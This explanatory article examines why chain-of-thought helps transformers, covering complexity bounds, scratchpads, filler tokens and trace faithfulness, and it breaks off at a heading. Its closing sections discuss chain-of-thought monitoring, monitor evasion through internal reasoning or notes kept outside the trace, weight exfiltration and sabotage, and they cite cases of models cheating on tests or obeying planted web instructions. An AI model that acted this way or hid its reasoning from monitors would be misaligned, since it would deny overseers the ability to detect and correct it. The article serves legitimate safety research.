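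|---|---|---|
| Parity of *N* bits | *N* | *N* |
| Product of two *N*-digit binary numbers | *N* | *N* log *N* |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | *N* |
| Whether a path connects two points in a network with *V* points and *E* links | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V* |

The proof for parity works because the answer can't be determined until every bit is known, whereas a single 0 determines the answer for AND. Amiri and colleagues show that if the number of written steps grows more slowly than the input, some of the input bits can be fixed so that the attention heads attend to those bits and miss most of the others. The transformer's answer is then determined even though, for example, 90% of the input could still change. That can be correct for AND but not for parity, so parity needs a number of steps proportional to the input's length.

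Experiments with ordinary trained transformers fit this result. For parity on strings of up to 500 bits, the full scratchpad listed the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, the first three, and so on. Models still succeeded when the scratchpad included only every second or third of these parities, but failed when it left out many more. In multiplication without a scratchpad, models mostly got the digits at both ends of the product right and failed on the middle ones, which depend on the most input digits. With the *N* log *N* scratchpad, small models succeeded at every length tested, up to 16 binary digits. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also wrote traces that grew at least in proportion to the input's length.

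Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, so the TC0 limit doesn't explain why models need written steps for them. Ordinary softmax attention can express parity without a scratchpad, but models rarely learn this solution for long inputs. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to parity's sensitivity, meaning that changing any single bit flips the result. Earlier work by Hahn and Rofin found that transformers can represent such functions only with very finely tuned weights. A small change in the weights ruins the solution, which makes it hard to reach through small training updates.

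The minimum lengths are for the worst case, so many inputs may need fewer steps. They also apply only to attention heads that each pick out one position. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn a much shorter scratchpad for any of these problems.

### A bound that needs no conjecture

The argument about five objects depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) does not rely on such conjectures. It uses a task that requires a chain of lookups. The input contains several tables followed by a query, and the result from one table, together with part of the query, determines where to look in the next.

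Placing the query last is essential. A transformer can merge neighbouring moves of the cups before it knows how the series began, but it can't merge these tables in advance, because each lookup also depends on the query. The tokens in the tables come before the query and can't attend to it. Only the tokens at the end have what they need to follow the chain, and they can do little more than one lookup per layer. Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer with *L* layers can't complete a chain of *L* lookups if

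$$H \cdot d \cdot p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where *H* is the number of attention heads in a layer, *d* the length of each head's vectors, *p* the precision in bits, and *n* the length of the prompt. One extra layer makes the task easy, even for a narrow network. So do written steps, which allow a transformer with a single layer to complete a chain of any fixed length.

This is a real proof that written steps add power, but it has no practical force for the models people use. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long a prompt has to be before the bound applies. Solving the inequality for *n* gives

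$$n \ge (H \cdot d \cdot p)^{2^{4L}}$$

Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, head vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers, so *Hdp* is 57,344. The bound starts to apply at about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. For Qwen-2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, the threshold is about 10^(10^77.8) tokens. Depth only partly explains these lengths, because by the same formula the bound would not apply to a single-layer network as wide as Qwen-2.5-7B until about 10⁷⁶ tokens.

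### From the theorems to real models

The TC0 limit also concerns inputs that grow without bound. If a 32-layer model could merge neighbouring rearrangements once per layer, it could track five objects through 2³², or about 4.3 billion, moves in a single pass, far more than fit in any context window. If each merge took four layers, it could track them through 256 moves. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a large model would lose track of the cups after 20 moves.

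The conjectures matter less in practice, since few experts expect TC0 to equal P. If the two were equal, a wide enough network could do in one pass anything that written steps allow. With fixed precision, written steps provably add power, because a single pass stays within AC0, which can't compute parity, while a transformer that writes one bit after another can.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that if no weights can solve a problem, training can't find any, but proving that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them. The proofs therefore better support the claim that some problems need written steps than the claim that models will use those steps well.

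Kurtulush tested whether the general pattern appears at ordinary lengths. The study compared direct answers, usually limited to 32 tokens, with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning in three open models from 2024. Written steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, but added at most 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and ARC. For Qwen-2.5-32B on GSM8K, the benefit depended on the number of calculation steps in a problem.

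| Calculation steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| With written steps | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| Number of problems | 48 | 444 | 294 | 14 |

The last column is based on 14 problems, and the model solved one of them without written steps. The evidence for the decline between three and four steps is much stronger. The benefit of writing was about as large when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, so memorized answers don't seem to explain it.

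One would expect this if a single pass can do only a limited number of steps in a row, but the number of layers is unlikely to be the whole reason. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers, or about nine for each step of a seven-step problem. Nine layers may be too few for one step of arithmetic, or the model may never have learned to fit the whole calculation into one pass. Kurtulush also concedes that the models did far more computation when they wrote, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of stored results from the benefit of extra processing. On HumanEval's programming tasks, reasoning first lowered the smallest model's score by 28.7 points, which neither explanation predicts.

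### The cost of notes that are never erased

A standard transformer can add tokens but not remove them, so its context grows with the time a calculation takes, even when the calculation needs little memory. After 1,000 rearrangements of the cups, a scratchpad contains 5,000 letters, of which only the last five still matter. The others take up space in the window and the cache. They also slow the model down, because each new token attends to all earlier ones, and they can interfere with finding the current arrangement.

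Being unable to erase matters most in searches. Suppose a puzzle has 20 yes-or-no unknowns and the only method is to try the roughly one million combinations. A person with a pencil and an eraser needs to keep only the 20 current guesses and a note of which alternatives remain. A model that can't erase has to keep a record of every failed attempt.

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to erase a model's working from the context once it has produced a result. The model writes one marker before a piece of working, another before the result, and a third after the result. The software then deletes the working and all three markers, leaving the result after the earlier text. To multiply 38 by 27, for example, the model might start a piece of working for 38 × 7, write 210 + 56, and give the result as 266. Only the 266 stays in the context. One piece of working can contain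 another, just as a function in a computer program can call other functions.

The software also has to recompute the keys and values for the result, because the old ones were computed from vectors that included information from the deleted working. The new ones contain only information from the result and the remaining text before it.

A result can also be a new question that replaces the old one. For example, a model working on a logic puzzle can replace its list of possibilities with a shorter one. Repeating such replacements keeps the text short even when the reasoning never reaches a natural end.

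Yang and colleagues prove that a fixed transformer with this rule can imitate any Turing machine. If the machine takes *T* steps and uses *S* squares of tape, the transformer writes on the order of *T* tokens and never needs a context much longer than *S*. If the model erased old text and rewrote its current state after every step, it would spend most of its time copying. In the proof, it does this only when the text is more than twice as long as the state it would keep, so the copying adds only a constant factor.

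With a context of polynomial length, the method can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Ordinary chain of thought with the same context length can solve only the problems in P, which most theorists believe is a smaller class. The method can still take an exponential number of tokens to solve PSPACE problems, because erasing reduces the memory needed but not the number of steps.

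The researchers tested the method on three kinds of puzzle. In SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. QBF is a harder version in which the formula must hold for every value of some of its variables. In Einstein's puzzle, the task is to work out which of five homeowners, who differ in nationality, pet and so on, owns the fish.

| Puzzle | Longest text without erasing | Longest text with erasing |
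|---|---|---|
| SAT, 10 variables | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens |
| QBF, 10 variables | 151,661 tokens | 649 tokens |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses | 151,192 tokens | 3,335 tokens |

A transformer with 25 million parameters, small by current standards, solved 97% of the five-house puzzles with erasing and 25% without. With three houses, both versions scored 99%. Both had a 2,048-token window, and the researchers truncated longer text, so the version without erasing lost most of its working on the larger puzzles. The comparison therefore tests memory management rather than reasoning ability. On QBF puzzles with three to six variables, where memory was not a constraint, erasing still reduced the computation needed for training.

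The models learned when to erase by imitating a hand-written algorithm that marked every piece of intermediate work. It's clear which results the next step needs in a logic puzzle, but in an open-ended argument the model may delete a detail that seems finished and turns out to matter later. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) proposes combining PENCIL's rule with an external memory, so that a model could clear its intermediate work and still consult information stored outside the context.

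### Starting again from a short note

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) uses a simpler rule that needs no markers. The model reasons in fixed-size chunks of, for example, 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the software clears the context and starts a new prompt containing a short piece of the previous chunk, such as its last tokens. The name refers to Markov processes, in which the future depends only on the present state.

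The model learns to work this way through reinforcement learning that rewards successful results, with no algorithm specifying what to keep. It can make progress only with what it carries over, so training favours writing a useful summary before the chunk ends.

Splitting the reasoning into chunks saves more computation as the reasoning gets longer. If a model writes 96,000 tokens in one trace, and each token attends to all earlier ones, it makes about 4.6 billion comparisons per attention head. Twelve separate chunks of 8,000 tokens take about 384 million, a twelfth as many (leaving aside the prompt and the carried-over text). The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length for a single trace, but in direct proportion to the length for chunks of a fixed size.

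Some commercial systems already do something similar when they condense a long context or pass notes from one window to the next. A short carried-over text works well for the cups example, because the model needs only the latest arrangement and its place in the list of moves. But the fixed chunk size limits which problems the model can solve. If a calculation produces 10,000 tokens of intermediate results, they won't fit into an 8,000-token chunk, however many chunks the model uses. PENCIL's context can grow when a calculation needs more memory.

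## Stored results or extra computation: what a written trace contributes

Deleting a model's intermediate text and keeping only a short note makes sense if the written text holds results that later steps need. Many researchers assume it does. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory in which models store and reuse intermediate results. But a model that writes before it answers also runs many more forward passes, and this extra computation might help regardless of what the text contains. The model may also have reached its answer before it started writing, in which case the text only explains that answer.

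### What each account predicts

Researchers can test these accounts by altering the trace. Suppose a model multiplies 38 by 27, writes "760, 266" and then answers 1,026. The table shows what should happen under each account if it alone were true.

| What the trace provides | Dots replace "760, 266" | Trace ends after "760" | "770" replaces "760" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored results | Accuracy drops | Accuracy drops, but less | The model answers 1,036 |
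| Extra computation | Accuracy stays the same with enough dots | Accuracy drops | The model still answers 1,026 |
| An explanation | The model still answers 1,026 | The model still answers 1,026 | The model still answers 1,026 |

Extra tokens can add computation in two ways. They give a model more positions to compute over in parallel, and dots provide these as well as words do. They can also allow more steps in a row, but only if the model writes down intermediate results. A test that replaces the written reasoning with dots can therefore separate the benefit of storage from that of extra positions, but not from that of extra sequential steps.

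### Scratchpads in 2021, worked examples in 2022

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues introduced the scratchpad in *Show Your Work* (2021) by training models to write out long addition. For 29 + 57, the model wrote a 6 and a carried 1, then an 8. The training problems had up to eight digits. On problems with nine or ten, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while accuracy with one rose with model size. Scratchpads also raised the accuracy of a large model given only four examples of evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. But after training on only 374 real programming problems, a model that traced every variable predicted the program's output correctly 5% of the time, against 10% for one that answered directly.

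Nye and colleagues gave both storage and extra computation as reasons why a written trace helps. They added that writing can stop small errors from building up. An internal vector that represents 760 slightly wrongly may pass its error to the next layer, whereas the token "760" is exact.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar benefit without any training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school word problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did not improve. On single-step problems, even large models gained very little or did worse.

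To find out why chain-of-thought prompting worked, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before the answer, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation for the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answers, which is evidence against extra computation as the explanation. Accuracy was also no better when the reasoning came after the answer, so the benefit doesn't come just from examples that remind the model of relevant knowledge. The dot test was weak, though, because the rows were short and the models hadn't been trained to use them.

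### Where writing helps

If the benefit comes from stored results, it should be largest on tasks that produce many of them. *To CoT or not to CoT* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

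Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and almost none on commonsense questions or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where either the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying out the plan. Writing helped mainly with carrying out the plan, which is where the intermediate values appear. A conventional program that solved the model's equations did even better. These results fit the storage account, but models that reasoned in writing also did more computation, and the comparisons did not correct for that.

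Kurtulush found large gains in mathematics and small gains on multiple-choice questions, which fits this pattern. Kurtulush had predicted that written reasoning would lower scores on the multiple-choice questions. In programming, it lowered the smallest model's score but raised that of Qwen-2.5-32B by 23.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 9.1.

The study is a small preprint by a single author, and its classification of the tasks is unreliable. Kurtulush assigned each benchmark to a type of problem from complexity theory, then had another language model classify individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of labels scored 0.293, far below the target of 0.7. They agreed on 96% of questions for GSM8K but only 1.5% for ARC, a set of science questions. This weakens the explanation in terms of problem types, but not the finding that mathematics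 gains most, which doesn't depend on the labels and matches Sprague's much larger survey. The models also answered 82% to 95% of the ARC questions correctly without writing out any reasoning, perhaps because some were in their training data, so there was little room for improvement.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Filler tokens such as dots offer a more direct test because they add positions without adding readable results. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced a commercial model's reasoning with dots and found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could use filler to match chain of thought on certain tasks, but only after training designed for the purpose.

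The theory explains why blank tokens such as dots can help and where they should stop helping. To find out whether any two numbers in a list of 100 add up to 1,000, a model with 10,000 blank tokens can assign one to each pair. The tokens check their pairs in parallel, and a later layer looks for a match. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses this idea to prove that transformers with a slightly idealized form of attention and a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve every problem in TC0 and nothing beyond it. Blank tokens should therefore not let a model track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of moves.

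Large models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured this effect in several Gemini and Claude models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that using the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that required linking three facts.

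Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They placed dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54%, 72% | — |
| Add two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
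| Find a letter | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect, because tokens there can't attend to the question. Numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less than ordered ones. The effect isn't universal. Qwen 3 480B, another very large model, improved slightly at finding letters but not at addition.

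The equations seem suited to a scratchpad, because each value depends on the one before: 51, 102, 81, 243, 164. To see how dots could help, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows which token a vector in a middle layer would produce if the network stopped there. Without filler, the values appeared in order at successively higher layers above the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order by layer but were spread across the dots. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it.

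Dots seem to help a model make better use of its layers, whereas writing out the steps lets it use those layers again for each step. The equations are probably short enough for a large model to solve in one run through its layers, at least some of the time, but a much longer chain would be too long to solve that way.

The dots also hold stored results, in a sense, because these models use the dots' cache entries to store results they haven't written. Brauer and colleagues took the cache entries for the dots in one problem and put them into another that had the same arithmetic but a different middle value. This changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% the model gave the answer to the problem the entries came from. The text was the same row of dots in both problems, so the change must have come from the keys and values cached for the dots.

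### One long chain or many short ones

Researchers can also separate the accounts by giving a model plenty of computation but preventing later steps from building on earlier ones. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain of thought with many short, independent ones whose answers were combined, for example by majority vote.

Mirtaheri and colleagues use a task based on a network of points and links with two separate parts. The model gets the links in random order and has to say which of two points is connected to a starting point. In the simplest version, each part is a single path. They treat each step of reasoning as looking up one point's neighbours. If the paths are ten links long, nine lookups are always enough to find the answer, but with four or fewer the model can do no better than chance.

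A harder version has a series of junctions, with two routes from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other. The model can't tell in advance which is shorter. If it must choose a route ten times and its chain of thought has only enough room for the shortest path, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right every time. A chain twice that length has room for even the longest path, so the model always reaches the end.

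If every short chain that runs out of room picks an answer at random, it would take about 190,000 of them for a majority vote to be right two times in three. Nearly all of that computation is wasted, because no chain can continue from where another stopped. If the output also showed which chains had reached the goal, far fewer would be needed, since a single success would be enough to determine the answer.

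A small transformer trained for this task and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the same kind of trade-off. Over part of the range, making up for slightly shorter chains took many more of them. When the researchers trained transformers on the task by reinforcement learning, the models gradually wrote longer chains.

This is good evidence that the total amount of computation doesn't explain the benefit of writing on problems where each step depends on the last. But the researchers chose the task because it has this property, so the result is weak evidence of how common such problems are in ordinary use.

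### Answers that come before the end of the trace

If a trace only explains an answer, cutting it short should not change the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked several small reasoning models for an answer before any reasoning, then stopped them after every sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. The table gives the share of questions on which a model's answer never changed, across six models and settings. The last column leaves out changes that the model soon reversed.

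| Task | Answer never changed | Ignoring brief changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 96–100% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 63–100% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% | 59–73% |
| Problems with a numerical answer | 8–31% | 13–38% |

For Qwen3-4B, Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed on only 32% of questions overall. That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since the answer almost never changed when the model chose a tool but usually changed when it had to calculate.

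Even when the answer did change, the models often kept writing long after the last change. Qwen3-4B produced another 760 tokens on average. Some of this text may be explanation, as the paper's title suggests, but some may be checking. A person who adds up a bill twice usually gets the same total, but the second addition is still useful because it could reveal a mistake.

Datta and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal vectors when its answer was final, and stopped the reasoning there. This saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by less than two percentage points. On numerical problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by roughly four points. Most, but not quite all, of the later text was therefore unnecessary.

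Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut traces short in a similar way but also checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the visible part. They used 250 grade-school problems and a much harder set from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in eleven languages. The table shows the English results for the largest model (32 billion parameters), averaged over all the points where the researchers cut the trace.

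| Problems | Accuracy | Accuracy counting only answers not yet in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Grade school | 75% | 53% |
| AIME | 18% | 6% |

On the easier problems, the model could often give the right answer from a trace that was cut off before the answer appeared. Liu and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning there mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed internally, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. If a trace for 38 × 27 stops after "760, 266", the model only has to add two numbers that are already in the text to get 1,026. Accuracy with no written reasoning is a better test of what the model can compute internally, and it was around 20% in several languages. So the model could sometimes solve these problems without a trace, but in most cases it needed at least part of one.

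Some traces clearly do not produce the answer that follows them. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models were asked to count the items in a long string. Of 697 wrong answers, 434 did not follow from the visible reasoning. In some of these cases, the model described counting without doing any. In others, it contradicted its reasoning or approved a number that had appeared before it began counting. One frontier model, whose estimated limit was 132 items, stopped its tally at 93 and said it would settle on 198, which was the correct answer.

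### What happens when the trace contains an error

If a model uses the results stored in its trace, inserting a mistake there should change its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested this and also tried cutting traces short. In both tests, models relied on the trace much more on some tasks than on others. They relied on it most on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Across tasks, reliance was only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy.

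Tests that insert an error into a trace are hard to interpret whether or not the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after "770" replaces "760", the model may not have used the trace, or it may have corrected the error by redoing the multiplication. If the answer changes, the model may just have copied a wrong number. Many traces end with a sentence that states the answer, and an error inserted there doesn't show whether the model used the steps before it.

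*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines this problem with GSM8K traces. In one test, the researchers removed the closing sentence and checked whether errors in earlier steps then mattered more. In another, they kept 500 correct calculations but changed the final stated answer, so a model had to follow either the steps or the last line. Models often followed the last line. Earlier experiments that found the end of a trace to be the most important part may therefore have measured where the answer appeared.

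Looking inside the model avoids some of these difficulties. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) trained classifiers to read the values of variables from a model's internal vectors while it worked through multi-step arithmetic. The values became readable during the reasoning, typically a few tokens before the model wrote them. This agrees with the pattern Brauer and colleagues found when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its equations. It fits better with each step computing a new result from those already written than with the model having worked everything out beforehand.

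### Which account fits which task

Storing intermediate results best explains why a written trace helps with long calculations and searches, where each step needs the result of the one before. Writing helps most on these tasks, running more chains can't replace a longer one, and the answer usually changes as the model writes. Extra computation from added token positions helps most clearly when a model has to look up and combine a few facts or solve a short set of equations, since dots alone raise accuracy on these tasks. When a model chooses a tool, and on roughly half of multiple-choice questions, the answer is usually fixed before the model writes anything, so most of the trace is explanation or checking.

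A single trace can do all of these things. For example, a model might need its notes to reach 1,026, then check the result twice and explain it to the user.

Larger models can solve some problems without the written steps that smaller models need. In Kurtulush's tests, the share of GSM8K problems that Qwen solved without written steps rose from 23.1% with 7 billion parameters to 39.9% with 32 billion. Liu and colleagues saw a similar trend on English grade-school problems with models of about the same two sizes. Their score, which counts only answers not yet in the trace, rose from 38% to 53%. On AIME it rose from 3% to 6%, so on hard problems all of these models still depended on what they had written.

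## From necessary notes to readable reasoning: the case for monitoring

When a model can't solve a hard problem without writing notes, anyone who reads them can see part of how it got its answer. AI developers hope to use this for safety. If a model has to write down the steps of a dangerous plan to carry it out, a reader may be able to discover the plan before the model acts on it.

The reader is usually a chain-of-thought monitor, an automated system that reads a model's reasoning trace and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or examine the case more closely. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already uses monitors in this way, both on its reasoning models and on agents it uses internally.

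The best-known case for the method comes from Korbak and colleagues. It depends on four claims:

1. The gravest harms that an AI system could cause require long chains of dependent reasoning steps.
2. In a standard transformer, such a chain has to pass through written tokens.
3. People can read those tokens.
4. The part of the reasoning that would give the harm away is among them.

Korbak and colleagues consider the first claim likely and argue that the second and third hold for current models. They don't assert that the fourth always holds. A trace could contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stays in the model's internal vectors.

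### Writing from need and writing from habit

A model might write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity. It might also tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, which they call propensity. For example, a large model may write the partial products 760 and 266 when multiplying 38 by 27, even if it could give 1,026 straight away.

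A model that writes out its reasoning only from habit could stop, for example if a developer rewards shorter traces or the model learns that monitors read what it writes. But as long as the model can't do a task internally, it needs to write out its reasoning to complete the task, whatever its incentives.

Monitors have already caught models cheating on tests or following instructions planted on a website. The traces in these cases sometimes contain open admissions, such as "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Korbak and colleagues concede that it is unclear how much of this success depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on their habit of doing so. Many of these acts seem simple enough to do without a trace, so habit probably explains much of the success. For acts this simple, an innocent-looking trace is only weak evidence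 that a model is safe.

### Harms that take planning and harms that don't

Copying its own weights to an outside computer or secretly sabotaging a project would probably require an AI system to plan ahead and anticipate how people would react. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks to involve such planning, but they leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

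An agent with access to a company's database could do great damage with a single command, and choosing that command may take no more reasoning than choosing a harmless one. Such cases will become more common as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. As models improve, they can also do more reasoning without writing it down, so a later, larger model may not need a written trace for a plan that requires one today.

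The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, accepts in its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that monitoring will miss harms that don't require complex reasoning. It therefore recommends monitoring as one layer of defence among several.

### From long reasoning to text that people can read

The claim that long reasoning has to pass through written tokens has the strongest support of the four, because it follows from a transformer's fixed depth. But the theory doesn't establish how many steps a real model can take before it has to start writing. A harmful plan with only a few steps might fit within 64 layers, so Korbak and colleagues recommend testing how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. The claim also applies only to standard transformers, and other architectures could carry long reasoning in their internal vectors.

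An agent can also keep notes outside its reasoning trace, in messages, code and files that it can read again later. A monitor that sees only the trace could miss these notes.

The theory's proofs hold whether or not people can make sense of the tokens. But Korbak and colleagues argue that learning to write from an enormous amount of human text leads models to use written reasoning much as people use language. Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers might gradually move traces away from plain English. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* notes that GPT-5 has produced gibberish in its traces, but says that models still mostly reason understandably where it matters.

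Developers could also spoil the traces by training them to look harmless, which might change the text without changing the behaviour behind it. The Frontier Model Forum advises its members to avoid such training where they can. It also doesn't recommend publishing traces, since companies might then feel pressure to clean them up.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

A trace is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour from what it observes. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 while doing a long multiplication. Its trace is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow it. A faithful trace can also be useless to a monitor if the relevant information is in a form the monitor can't interpret.

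Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this test is too strict, because a trace can leave something out without giving a false account. The objection matters less for monitoring, because a monitor reading the trace can't tell that the hint influenced the answer if the trace gives no sign of it, whether or not the omission counts as unfaithful.

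Researchers disagree about whether monitorability belongs to the model alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as an intrinsic property of the model, independent of the monitor's abilities. Guan and colleagues treat it as a property of both the model and the monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* supports the second view. It proves that monitoring can work only if the trace carries information about the output, but that this isn't enough, because the monitor also has to extract the information and use it well. Published scores therefore depend partly on which monitor the researchers used.

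### Tests in which the model needs its trace

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for the poor results of many faithfulness tests. A typical hint in these tests names the answer, so the model can use it without any written reasoning, and the trace may only justify an answer the model already has. They argued that traces become monitorable when the model needs them to reach its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report that monitorability was perfect or nearly perfect in Emmons's experiments where the model needed the trace.

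METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) describes a larger test of the same idea. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then gave the model a clue to the answer. Lucky guesses were unlikely because the answers were whole numbers, so a model that now got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue.

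The 131 clues varied in difficulty. An easy one might state the answer. In a harder one, the answer was the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR estimated each model's confidence in a clue's solution when the model had to answer without a reasoning trace. If this confidence was 1% or less, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning.

METR found 21,272 runs in which a model used a clue of this kind. Only three of them plausibly contained neither a mention of the clue nor the main steps of working it out. This standard is looser than strict faithfulness, which requires the trace to acknowledge the clue. By the strict standard, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues.

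METR also gave traces to a monitor that had not seen the clues and asked it whether the model had used one. The monitor recognized 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly answered no for 96.2% of those without. It still caught about 99% when the model could understand the clue without writing anything. In this test, the models therefore habitually wrote down enough for the monitor to detect their use of a clue, even when they didn't need to.

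The experiment may make monitoring look somewhat easier than it is. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise tended to ignore them. The runs without clues also used easier problems, which the model had solved at least once by itself. The monitor saw both the problem and the trace, so a correct answer to a very hard problem may have been a further sign that the model had used a clue.

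### OpenAI's evaluations of December 2025

METR's test covers one kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a broader set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The evaluations fall into three types.

| Type | What the monitor has to detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Why the model's behaviour changed | Whether a hint in the prompt influenced the answer |
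| Process | Which steps the model took | Which theorem it used in a maths problem |
| Outcome-property | A property of what the model produced | Whether it cheated on a coding task |

The main score multiplies two rates, the share of positive cases that the monitor flags and the share of negative cases that it leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{property present}) \times P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{property absent})$$

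A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases by tossing a coin scores 0.25. If a monitor flags 90% of the positive cases and clears 80% of the negative ones, it scores 0.72. On this scale, METR's monitor would score about 0.96. (The intervention evaluations use a modified version, because nobody can tell for certain in which individual runs the hint made the difference.)

OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and final answer. Models also became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. But monitorability was very low on a test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its judgement to please the user.

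OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger, about equally capable model that reasoned briefly. The models it compared had pretraining budgets that differed by a factor of up to 100. The result fits the finding that larger models can do more reasoning internally. Choosing the smaller model requires more computation and can slightly reduce performance, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well.

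Monitors also did better when researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, and let the monitor read the new reasoning trace. Reading only the model's reply helped less. The models' reasoning included information that they left out of their replies.

These evaluations measure different abilities. Detecting that a model cheated is close to what a safety monitor has to do, while identifying a theorem mainly tests whether the model spells out its steps. OpenAI includes harmless tasks partly because well-behaved models provide few examples of misbehaviour, but acknowledges that success on these tasks may not predict success in real cases.

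### How training changes what traces contain

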